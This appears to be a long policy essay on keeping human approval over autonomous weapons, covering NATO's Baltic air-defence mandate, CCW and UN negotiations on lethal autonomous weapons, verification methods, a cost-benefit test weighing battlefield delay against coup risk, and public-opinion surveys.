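On 19 September 2025 three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and Estonia began pressing for faster decisions. Until then NATO's mission in the Baltic states had been air policing, in which fighters identify and escort intruders. Members also set their own rules for how and where their weapons could be used. Ziarul de Gardă's *Aliații NATO vor să ofere comandantului suprem mai multă libertate*, relaying a Politico report from June 2026, describes complaints that these differing rules stopped the supreme commander from responding quickly to threats. A proposal then before the allies would let him move air defences between countries and set alert levels without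 formal approval.

At their summit in Ankara in July 2026, the allies agreed to turn air policing into air defence. Reuters' *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence* quotes Lithuania's president as saying that the new mandate allows pilots to destroy "objects that pose a threat". The mandate took effect in August, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026). In mid-September, Italian fighters operating under it shot down a drone, probably Russian, over Lithuania.

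According to *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, in the newsletter Großwald, the authority to fire now passes from the supreme commander through an operations centre at Uedem in Germany to the pilot. Radio Free Europe reported that Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, described the steps to Estonian public broadcasting. Radar or another sensor finds the object, the pilot identifies it by eye, and somebody confirms that shooting it down will not cause harm on the ground. The pilot may then fire without contacting a national government, though governments may still restrict how their own jets are used.

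How much this speeds up a response is unclear, because the old and new procedures are largely secret. Jaak Tarien, a former head of Estonia's air force, says in ERR News' *Former Air Force chief* that he can't confirm that pilots used to need political approval. Jets on the mission had also already shot down stray drones. A Romanian F-16 shot one down over Estonia on 19 May, and a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. Latvia's defence minister said NATO's command had made the decision to shoot down the second drone.

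Tarien argues for delegation as much on grounds of information as of speed. An officer on duty can see the radar picture and talk to observation posts, while a minister would have to judge from a telephone call. He warns that a radar track alone can't rule out a hobby pilot in a Cessna, so in peacetime somebody must identify the object by other means. He still thinks pilots were right to shadow the MiGs instead of shooting at them.

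This change gives some support to the speed objection, because governments under pressure loosened their control over individual shots. But they agreed to it unanimously, and the result resembles a defensive exemption. It appears broader than the one proposed earlier, since the mission also covers crewed aircraft. The Council still has a say in joint operations.

### Different rules for AI

Drone defence will increasingly rely on software that identifies targets, and the allies disagree on how far to trust it. Kreps reports that NATO officials at the Sigonella air base in Italy acknowledge the problem. Member states are introducing AI-enabled systems, but each applies its own confidence thresholds and operating rules.

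She imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the software recommends it, and the other waits for a person to review the target. The mismatch could delay a strike, duplicate surveillance and waste fuel, and over time the allies might stop trusting each other.

Different thresholds can also weaken the strictest ally's rule. Suppose one country's battery may fire when its software is 90 percent confident that an object is a hostile drone, while its neighbour requires 98 percent confidence and a human check. If both batteries can reach an object that scores 94 percent, a commander in a hurry will assign it to the first. The neighbour's caveat binds only its own crews, so it does not protect an aircraft that another ally can shoot down.

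Kreps recommends common confidence thresholds and standard records of the software version and evidence behind each recommendation. A common threshold helps only if different models' scores mean the same thing. At a score of 94 percent, one model may be right in 94 cases out of 100, while another is right in 80. Kreps also suggests giving several units the same data in exercises and comparing what they do, which could expose such differences before a war.

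### What a NATO veto cannot stop

An objection in the Council can keep the alliance from acting together, but members can still use their own forces. Greece could keep its pilots out of the Kosovo campaign but could not have grounded American bombers, which remained under American command. If a domestic panel had to approve the use of a country's only army, its refusal would leave no other army free to fight. NATO's record is therefore better evidence that many governments can agree on fast defences in advance than that a state could fight well while several people can halt its forces.

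The consensus rule also does not prevent a coup inside a member state. Greece had belonged to NATO for 15 years when colonels seized power in April 1967. They used Prometheus, a contingency plan for suppressing a communist uprising. The plan already specified whom units should arrest and what they should occupy. A state that approves plans in advance also needs independent people to control their activation.

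## Agreements under which rivals also keep human approval

A state might keep its approval rule more easily if its rivals accepted a similar one. If both sides must wait for human approval before they attack, neither gains much of an advantage from the other's delay.

The agreement would only have to require one human approver. Under the earlier assumptions, any three of five people answer about as fast as one named person, so a country using such a panel could roughly keep pace with a rival that waits for a single commander. The rival would probably reject a requirement for more approvers, because a ruler who controls his army alone has no reason to sign a treaty that gives several of his officials a veto over it.

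### Four kinds of limit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban two types of autonomous weapon, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*: those whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and those that attack people directly. A rival could obey both bans and still send a fully automated swarm against ships, radars and missile launchers, the targets for which speed matters most.

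A duty of human control would do more to limit speed. Most proposals would require one responsible human, and their effect depends on what that person must approve. If that person must confirm each engagement, both sides' drones have to wait for an operator, and neither side can use drones whose communications are jammed. If that person must approve only the mission, both sides' drones can attack at machine speed once they are in the air. In either case, the sides would differ only in whether a launch needs one signature or several, which is a small difference.

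Limits on numbers or deployment give the defender time. Suppose two rivals agree to keep their attack drones 200 km farther from the border. A drone flying at 180 km/h then takes another 67 minutes to arrive, which is long enough for almost any panel to meet. The same agreement applied to missiles flying at 900 metres per second would add less than four minutes.

Other agreements set out practices for avoiding accidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their warships would keep clear of each other and would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Such rules make a stray drone less likely to start a war and may calm a government that is considering automation out of fear, but they would not slow down a deliberate attack.

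Duties of control and limits on deployment would therefore do the most to ease the pressure against multi-party approval. Diplomats have spent most of their effort on bans and duties of control.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

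On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. A few days later its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, measures to reduce risks, and a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law of war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

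The description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explains that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the machine picks the individual ones. The 40 drones in the earlier swarm example, with eight classes of warship on their list, would count. A weapon sent against a particular formation that staff had identified might not. A government could try to exploit this distinction by describing an entire fleet as one formation.

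The requirement of human judgment can be interpreted broadly. Before the vote, Türkiye stated that it creates no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control, and that the text allows autonomous functions within mission limits that a human has already authorised. On that reading, both advance approval by five independent officials and one general's signature on a very broad mission would comply.

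The group had considered a stricter text. According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed several omissions that matter for an approval rule, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

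### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to open treaty negotiations and finish them within a year. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and a five-year process, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported.

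The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Because the group again works by consensus, the states that blocked a negotiating mandate in November can also block a treaty in 2028.

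The General Assembly decides by majority vote, and the results there look very different.

| Year | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Keeping human control over nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| 2025 | Military AI and international security | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026 | Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The 2026 vote took place on 29 October in the First Committee, which includes all UN member states. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

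None of these resolutions is binding, and a vote against one does not always mean that a state rejects human control. The United States, Britain and France voted against the 2025 text on nuclear command, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Who opposes binding rules, and why

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states that support a binding treaty and about a dozen that oppose one (Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). In August it had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements (Stop Killer Robots (2026)).

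The opponents include several states that make the most advanced weapons, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they want more freedom to develop them. Their stated reasons vary. Russia repeated at the preparatory meeting in September that existing law is enough, and said that such weapons can reduce harm to civilians. The United States also emphasised existing law, and asked for more time to work out how it applies. India, which wants to continue discussions, warned against stigmatising the technology and said that states live in "different security realities".

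That last phrase states the speed objection in diplomatic language. A state that expects an attack has more to lose from a rule that its enemy may ignore. A treaty signed in peacetime doesn't change this unless somebody can check that the enemy obeys it.

China's position is unclear. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, supporting a binding treaty "when conditions have matured". RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, lists China among the states that support a new protocol or are ready to. Accounts of France's and Germany's positions also conflict. RBC-Ukraine reports that they preferred a non-binding agreement, while IBTimes UK lists them among the states that want a strict timetable for binding rules.

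Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty by majority, as they did for landmines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in November that states have agreed on treaties within 15 months. Such a treaty might make these weapons less respectable and discourage their sale. But Russia would not sign, so the treaty would not stop Russian weapons from acting faster than those of a rival that requires human approval.

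### What Washington and Beijing have said to each other

Two rivals can reach an agreement without facing 128 vetoes. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House summary. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together.

The statement is a single sentence in each government's account of a meeting. It covers only nuclear weapons and includes no way to verify compliance. Neither side had to change its command system to comply, since an order from one president already counts as human control. The statement is still a useful precedent because it names a decision that both governments think a machine should not make.

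The United States and China have since come a little closer to addressing conventional weapons. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American delegation in Geneva said that Xi and President Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at an APEC summit, a meeting of Pacific Rim leaders. That discussion falls short of a commitment to keep such control.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel is a practice for avoiding accidents. If an American drone boat fired on a Chinese patrol ship because of a software fault, a call within minutes might prevent a second shot.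 The call would help much less if the Chinese ship's defences had already returned fire automatically, so the channel works best when both sides still require human approval before they escalate.

### What an inspector can see

Arms control inspectors have mostly counted and measured objects. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their different warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no such measurement, and that methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

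An approval rule is hard to inspect because the number of signatures a drone needs before it arms its warhead may be one figure in a settings file. An army could change that figure from three to zero and send the new file to thousands of drones within minutes. By comparison, inspectors had to give at least 32 hours' notice of a visit under New START, the treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces that expired in February 2026.

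Suppose inspectors had a way to detect an altered drone. If a rival had 1,000 drones and had secretly altered 50, inspectors who opened 45 at random would find at least one altered drone about 90 percent of the time. Random checks are therefore quite good at catching a state that always keeps some altered drones in its force, but they cannot catch one that waits until the night of the attack to alter them.

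Even an accurate settings file doesn't show who holds the keys. A general who holds all five can produce three valid signatures alone. An inspector might meet five officials, watch them sign, and still not know whether any of them would dare to refuse. An agreement meant only to equalise speed needs to establish only that somebody must approve. Each country's own institutions can deal with the question of who would dare to refuse.

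### Exercises, hardware and records

Rivals could invite each other's officers to watch exercises. The visitors might see that a drone swarm stays on the ground until every required official approves the launch, then ask for a second trial in which one official refuses. But the hosts could load different software after the visitors leave, or keep observers away from some exercises. The Vienna Document, a set of European rules on military openness, requires states to invite observers to exercises involving at least 13,000 troops. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for a joint exercise that Western governments believed was several times larger.

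Response times give observers some evidence of whether a human approved an attack. If a swarm responds to a new target in half a second, nobody approved that attack individually. A slow response doesn't prove that someone did, because a fully automated drone can be programmed to wait 30 seconds. Observers also learn how long the approvers take and perhaps where they work, which a future enemy would want to know.

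Hardware checks could go further. Suppose each drone has an arming chip like the one in the swarm example, and the chip also checks the signatures. Both sides examine the chip's program and record its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program at all. An inspector later picks a drone and sends its chip a random number. The chip returns that number and the hash of the program it is running, signed with a key built into the hardware. Because the number is different each time, a recording of an old reply won't work.

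This would catch an altered program on a drone that the inspector can reach. It would miss drones in an undeclared warehouse, and a wire that connects the targeting computer to the warhead and bypasses the chip. Inspectors could look for the wire by taking a few drones apart, but the owner may refuse because that would reveal how the weapon works. In its September statement, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the experts' text requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. The owner could also defeat the check by swapping the chips just before a war, though replacing hardware in 10,000 drones takes far longer than changing a file, and somebody might notice.

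The last remedy is to share records after something has gone wrong. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often cannot establish how much people were involved in a particular attack. Each state could keep a log of its approvals and deposit the log's hash with a neutral country every evening. If a drone then sank a ferry, the state that owned the drone could disclose that day's log, and the neutral country could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it since.

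A state could still write a false log on the day, leave out secret missions, or refuse to open the log. The records also come too late to help the victims, or an army that has just lost a battle to a rival that cheated. They are more useful in a crisis that neither side wants, when a government has a strong interest in proving that an attack was a mistake.

Together these methods could make cheating more difficult, but a weak check may do harm. Suppose a state thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival keeps human approval, and that an honest rival would pass inspection 95 percent of the time and a cheating one 70 percent. A pass would raise the state's estimate only to 67 percent. If a cheating rival passed only 20 percent of the time, a pass would raise it to 88 percent. Under the weaker check, a failure would lower the estimate to 20 percent, which means that one failure in five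 would come from an honest rival. A state that wants to match its rival might then automate because of a false alarm, so inspectors should get a second look before either government acts on a failure.

### Wanting an enemy to keep human control

Some people argue that a state should want its adversaries to keep human control, with or without a treaty. An adversary's faulty drone may hit the state's ships. A human commander can notice that an attack makes no sense, answer a phone call, or accept a surrender. A commander may also refuse an order to start a war, as soldiers sometimes refuse to join a coup.

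The argument is sound, though limited, and governments have acted on it. In 1962 an American official publicly described the new locks on nuclear weapons, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. A state could do the same today by publishing a design for an approval chip. It would give up little by doing so, provided the design stayed secure once everyone knew how it worked.

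A state wants its enemy to keep human control because it makes the enemy slower. The enemy knows this and will be suspicious of advice to require more human approvals. This gives each side a reason to want restraint from the other, but not to practise it alone, so both could still automate, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But because each would be safer if the other waited, each has restraint to offer in exchange for the other's.

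During a war, a country may even prefer that its enemy not require human approval, because an army that has learned to fool the enemy's targeting software would rather face the software than an experienced officer. The case for human control is strongest before a war and in the first hours of a crisis, when both governments may still want to stop.

### How much weight such agreements can bear

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examine past attempts at arms control and argue that success depends on whether states want the limit and whether they can make it work. States are more willing to give up a weapon if it seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. An agreement is more workable if its terms are clear, states can tell whether others comply, and it needs only a few participants. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all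 military AI is impractical but narrower agreements may be possible.

A duty of human approval does badly on most of these points. Full automation promises a large military advantage, particularly against jamming. The duty is also less clear than "no gas" was, because "control and human judgment" can mean an operator watching every shot or a general signing an approval a month earlier. Compliance is hard to observe. The duty does better on the number of participants, because a state with one dangerous rival needs only that rival's agreement.

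Scharre and Lamberth suggest that when states cannot inspect a weapon's software, they could limit features that others can observe, such as its physical characteristics or behaviour. For rivals that keep human approval, this favours limits on where weapons are and how many there are. They could keep attack drones a certain distance from the border, cap the number of launchers in a region, or ban uncrewed vessels from a strait. Each side can check much of this by satellite, and moving several thousand drones to the front takes days, which gives the other side's approvers time to sign missions before an attack begins.

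A state could rely on an agreement of this kind for warning, as long as it kept monitoring its rival. It could not safely rely on a rival's promise to wait for human approval, because the rival could break the promise in minutes and the state might not find out until it was attacked. The promise is still worth having because it may reduce the pressure to automate in peacetime, but the state's own approval rule must be acceptable to it even if the promise proves false.

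## When a state could keep several approvals while its rivals automate

A state that cannot count on its rivals to wait for human approval must decide whether to keep its own rule. As in the earlier comparison, it has to weigh the extra chance of defeat against the protection from a seizure of power. It should estimate both over the same period and include the chance that no war occurs, because the rule can lead to defeat only if there is a war.

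### The test

Let *p* now stand for the chance of a major war in any one year, and *d* for the amount by which the rule lowers the chance of winning that war. *D* is the cost of defeat. On the other side, *r* is the amount by which the rule lowers the yearly chance of a seizure of power, and *A* is the cost of a seizure. The rule is worth having if:

*r* × *A* > *p* × *d* × *D*

Suppose a seizure would be exactly as bad as a defeat, so that *A* and *D* cancel out. In one hypothetical case, the chance of war is 2 percent a year and the rule lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. To be worth keeping, the rule must cut the risk of a seizure by more than 0.1 points a year, or more than one seizure per thousand years. In another, the chance of war is 10 percent a year and the rule lowers the chance of winning by 20 points, so it must cut the risk of a seizure by more than 2 points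 a year, or more than one seizure every fifty years.

Two points is a lot. Forethought's figure of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 works out at a little over 2 percent per country per year, if there were about 140 states on average. Few of those coups happened in stable democracies. A rule can't remove more risk than there is, so a stable democracy would fail the test in the second case unless automation had made a seizure of power there far more likely than it used to be.

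The rule may also change the chance of war, because a rival who expects a slow response may be readier to attack. Let *e* be the increase in the yearly chance of war, and *L* the chance of losing without the rule. The expected yearly loss from defeat is *p* × *L* × *D* without the rule and (*p* + *e*) × (*L* + *d*) × *D* with it. Subtracting one from the other gives the full cost:

*p* × *d* × *D* + *e* × (*L* + *d*) × *D*

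Both cases above assume that *e* is zero. If *e* is half a point in the first case and *L* is 30 percent, the second term adds 0.175 points, and the rule must cut the risk of a seizure by 0.275 points instead of 0.1. The state would then lose more from looking slow than from being slow. But *e* could also be negative, since approvers may stop an accidental attack that would have started a war. If the rule lowered the chance of war by 0.3 points a year, it would be worth having even if it prevented no coups.

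### How little anyone knows about the inputs

Nobody can measure these quantities well. Great powers have fought each other roughly twice a century, which suggests a *p* of about 2 percent for great-power wars. At that rate, a gap as long as the one since 1945 would occur by chance about a fifth of the time, so it is weak evidence that the danger has fallen. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that he could find no downward trend in the incidence or deadliness of war over the last 200 years.

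Estimates for a single dispute also differ widely. In late 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) was a 1 percent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months, or about 2 percent a year. In *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a full blockade a 40 percent chance by 2030 and 70 percent by 2035, which implies about 13 percent a year between the two dates. The forecasts cover different periods and events, and only 86 people had contributed to the blockade forecast.

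Even the same news can support opposite conclusions. In *Where There Is No Will*, Hõbepappel (2026) thought an attack on Taiwan unlikely after purges in China's military leadership. But he added that Xi Jinping might have removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang considered an immediate attack infeasible. In that case, the purge would be a bad sign.

The most uncertain input is *r*. It depends on how often somebody would attempt a seizure, how often the attempt would succeed without the rule, and what share of those successes the rule would prevent. If the three figures were 0.5 percent a year, one half and 60 percent, *r* would be 0.15 percentage points, which is enough for the first case but far too little for the second. No country has had a largely automated army, so none of the three can be estimated from past experience.

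A state can still use the test by working out a range. If it believes that *p* lies between 1 and 5 percent and *d* between 1 and 20 points, and again treats *A* and *D* as equal, the required *r* lies between 0.01 points and 1 point. A government should adopt the rule if it thinks automation has raised the risk of a seizure by several points and the rule would remove most of that increase, but not if it thinks the rule would remove less than a hundredth of a point. Between these two cases, the estimate of *r* matters most because it is the least certain, followed by *d*, which the state can do most to change.

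### What guarding against coups has cost other armies

The nearest historical evidence on *d* comes from coup-proofing, which means weakening or dividing an army so it cannot overthrow the government. Governments typically do this by promoting officers for loyalty and limiting communication between branches. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, found that states that coup-proof their armies are substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after allowing for their type of government and material strength.

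Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that armies excluding officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose. If an army would otherwise lose 10 percent of its wars, tripling that rate gives a *d* of 20 points, as in the second invented case. Armies with a large role in domestic administration also lost at nearly three times the rate of others. But ideological training and the presence of paramilitary forces had no significant effect, so the added risk of losing seems to depend on the method of control.

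Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate different units. Multi-party approval doesn't require a state to promote incompetent officers or to stop its air force from talking to its army. It could still cause the same damage if officers stopped proposing attacks because they expected a refusal, or if the navy's and the air force's missions went to different panels.

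Pilster and Böhmelt also conclude that the effect of coup-proofing depends on how much of it a state does compared with its opponent. A rival that purges its generals may lose more than a state loses by waiting for approvals. According to Hõbepappel, China's army had not yet adopted the joint training it would need for a successful blockade or landing.

The rule might even bring a military benefit. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavy coup-proofing was associated with more civil wars only where coup risk was high. He argues that leaders who fear a coup hesitate to send their best-armed loyal units away to fight. A government whose weapons cannot attack the capital without several signatures has less reason to keep those units at home.

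### What lowers the military cost

Distance gives approvers time. A fleet at 20 knots needs almost a week to cross 6,000 km of ocean, and the state can approve many missions before it arrives. Distance is no help against cyber attacks and little help against long-range missiles.

Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike limit what an enemy can gain from winning battles. A rival with an automated army might destroy a nuclear-armed state's forward bases in an afternoon, but it would hesitate to march on the capital. The state could therefore lose a campaign because of a slow start and still keep its independence, which reduces *D* as well as *d*.

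Allies with forces nearby can fight while the state's own approvers deliberate, provided they do not need the same approvals. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders who have weakened their armies to prevent coups already look for substitutes when they face a foreign threat, including alliances and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These weapons would be a poor way to make up for slow approvals, since most states have renounced them by treaty and a new nuclear programme might provoke the war it was meant to prevent.

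Large stocks make early losses less important. If a state loses 2,000 drones on the first day because approval is slow, it keeps 80 percent of a force of 10,000 but only a third of a force of 3,000. Hardened defences also help, because aircraft in concrete shelters can survive an attack that would destroy them on an open runway. The approvers and their communications links need shelter too, or an enemy could stop new missions with a few missiles.

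A state gives up the least by requiring approval only at levels where time allows it. Defensive fire has standing permission, and attacks need signatures before launch. Delay then hurts the state mainly when it needs a new mission or a wider war.

### Three kinds of country

The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the same test can give different answers.

| Country and rule | Yearly chance of war | Fall in chance of winning | Cost of defeat compared with a seizure | Cut in yearly seizure risk needed |
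|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant great power | 2% | 5 points | One quarter | 0.025 points |
| Small frontline state, approval for every attack | 10% | 20 points | Equal | 2 points |
| Small frontline state, approval for missions only | 10% | 2 points | Equal | 0.2 points |
| Island, blockade | 10% | 1 point | Equal | 0.1 points |
| Island, invasion | 2% | 10 points | Equal | 0.2 points |

A distant great power has the strongest case for requiring several approvals. If it loses a war on the far side of an ocean, it loses influence and perhaps an ally, but it still governs itself. Its automated army would also give more power than any other to someone plotting to seize control. Its allies near the front may disagree with the rule, because a war slowed by approvals could end with them occupied.

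The small frontline state would probably be reckless to require several signatures for every attack. A 10 percent chance of war each year means a 65 percent chance of at least one war in ten years, and enemy tanks may be two hours from its capital. It could still have several people approve in advance the missions for the first day of an invasion, limit those missions to enemy forces on its own side of the border, and require new signatures for strikes across the border.

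Deterrence matters even more to such a state. If it has a 50 percent chance of losing a war anyway and the narrower rule makes war one percentage point more likely each year, the required cut in seizure risk rises from 0.2 to 0.72 percentage points. The state should let its neighbour know that the first day's missions are already signed, while keeping the details secret. If it can't convince the neighbour of this, it may do better to keep multi-party approval only for force at home.

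An island faces two dangers that leave different amounts of time for decisions. A blockade works over weeks or months, so several people have time to consider whether to fire on a blockading ship, and they have good reason to, because firing could start a full war. An invasion would probably begin with missiles aimed at airfields, headquarters and communications, after which the approvers might be unable to reach anyone. If the two dangers are separate, the island must add the two requirements together, which means it needs a cut of 0.3 points. It can reduce the larger requirement by signing missions against a landing fleet when the ships begin to assemble, and by placing approvers at several protected sites.

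### Exercises with and without the rule

Exercises could replace some of these guesses. The US Air Force already runs experiments of roughly the right kind, although they test software rather than approval rules. In July 2025 its crews chose weapons for a set of targets, first by themselves and then with AI tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the organisers compared speed, quantity and quality. The software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as the people.

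Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were workable. The AI tools were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable. But the organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, and the company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data to suit it. A test of an approval rule could mislead in similar ways, overestimating *d* if the approvers had never practised and underestimating it if the scenario suited them.

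In a fair exercise, comparable crews would fight the same battles, and each crew would try them with and without the approval rule. Requests would reach the approvers at night and during other work, with some of their communication links cut. The organisers would also plant bad requests, such as a strike on a school that an old file lists as a barracks, or an order to send armed robots to the parliament, labelled as a security drill.

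They would then count three things:

1. **Missed deadlines.** How many targets escaped, or hit something, while the crew was waiting for an answer?
2. **Wrong approvals.** How many of the mistaken strikes did the panel sign?
3. **Blocked unlawful orders.** How many of the planted orders did the panel stop that would otherwise have gone ahead?

The counts are useful only together. A panel that signs everything within ten seconds will miss few deadlines and stop no coups.

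The runs without the rule must use the automated force the state expects to have. In its present force, human operators might refuse some of the planted orders, which would make the panel seem unnecessary.

Detecting a small effect takes many trials. If a force wins 70 percent of its battles without the approval rule and 50 percent with it, about 90 battles of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If it wins 65 percent with the rule, the same chance of detection would take about 1,400 battles of each kind. An army couldn't stage that many with real crews, but it could measure the approvers' delays in a few dozen exercises and feed them into thousands of simulated battles. The results would then depend on the simulation's assumptions about how wars are won, and experts disagree about those.

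Exercises reveal less about *r*. A panel that blocks all 20 planted orders might still let through as many as 14 percent of such orders in the long run. Approvers in an exercise also know that nobody will arrest their families if they refuse. And no exercise can show how often a real president or general would give such an order.

### Suspending the rule in a war

A state could keep the rule in peacetime and suspend it when war comes. If war occurs in 2 years out of 100, the rule is absent only 2 percent of the time, but those two years contain 29 percent of the total risk if a seizure is 20 times as likely in a war year as in a peaceful one.

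Nobody knows the true ratio. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states, which they attribute to war closing off many of the ways elites plot and carry one out. That is reassuring about generals who want to overthrow a president, but less so about a president who uses the war to stay in power permanently. The finding also comes from wars that human armies fought. An officer who runs a drone army from the capital can plot there more easily than one who is at the front with his brigade.

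Suspension also comes too late for the first hours of a war, when delay may do the most damage. Standing permissions and missions signed in advance have to cover those hours. In a long war, suspension can relieve approvers who cannot keep up with the number of missions.

The president and the commanders should not be able to suspend the rule by themselves, since it exists to restrain them. The legislature could suspend it by majority vote, after whoever asks for the suspension has shown how much time there is and what harm waiting would do. If an attack prevents the legislature from meeting, a majority of all the approvers could suspend the rule for 72 hours. Absent approvers would count as votes against, so that a plotter could not detain most of them and win the vote with the rest.

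A first suspension might last 30 days, with each renewal harder to obtain. South Africa's constitution treats states of emergency this way. They end after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends them, by a simple majority the first time and by 60 percent after that. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed majorities that eventually rise to 80 percent in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). In a war lasting several years, though, a minority of legislators could restore the rule while the army still needed it suspended.

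The rule should return automatically on a fixed date, to avoid another dispute about whether hostilities have ended. The codes that let one commander launch missions alone could expire on that date, and the control stations would then require several signatures again. Drones already in the air would finish their missions under the old terms, so a jammed swarm would not shut down during an attack.

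The suspension can also be partial. A state might require one signature instead of three for missions in a named combat zone, while leaving the records, the recall powers and the rules for force at home unchanged. The end of the war needs particular care, because the army is then at its largest and most of its weapons are about to come home. The state should lock those weapons before they leave the combat zone.

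### What the public accepts

A rule that voters do not care about will probably not outlast the first crisis. The best recent evidence on public opinion is in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted between January and March 2026. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it is for an AI-controlled defence system to find and destroy enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. On the same scale, they rated how strongly they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

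| Country | Fully autonomous lethal defence is appropriate | Never without human control |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Respondents in every country strongly endorsed human control as a principle, yet average support for the autonomous defence system fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Many respondents must have agreed at least somewhat with both. They may see a defence that fires at attackers as an exception, or they may find the principle easier to endorse than to apply.

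Living near a threat does not by itself explain the differences between countries. Respondents in Taiwan were the most willing to accept the autonomous system, but those in Finland, which has a long border with Russia, were among the least willing. Across the six military uses of AI in the survey, people who thought AI carried greater risks were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will. This is the public's version of the speed objection, but the survey cannot confirm that people reason this way.

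The averages leave out people who said they could not judge. In France, 28.5 percent gave that answer for all six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. The sample covers only internet users, and Jungherr and colleagues treat comparisons between countries as approximate.

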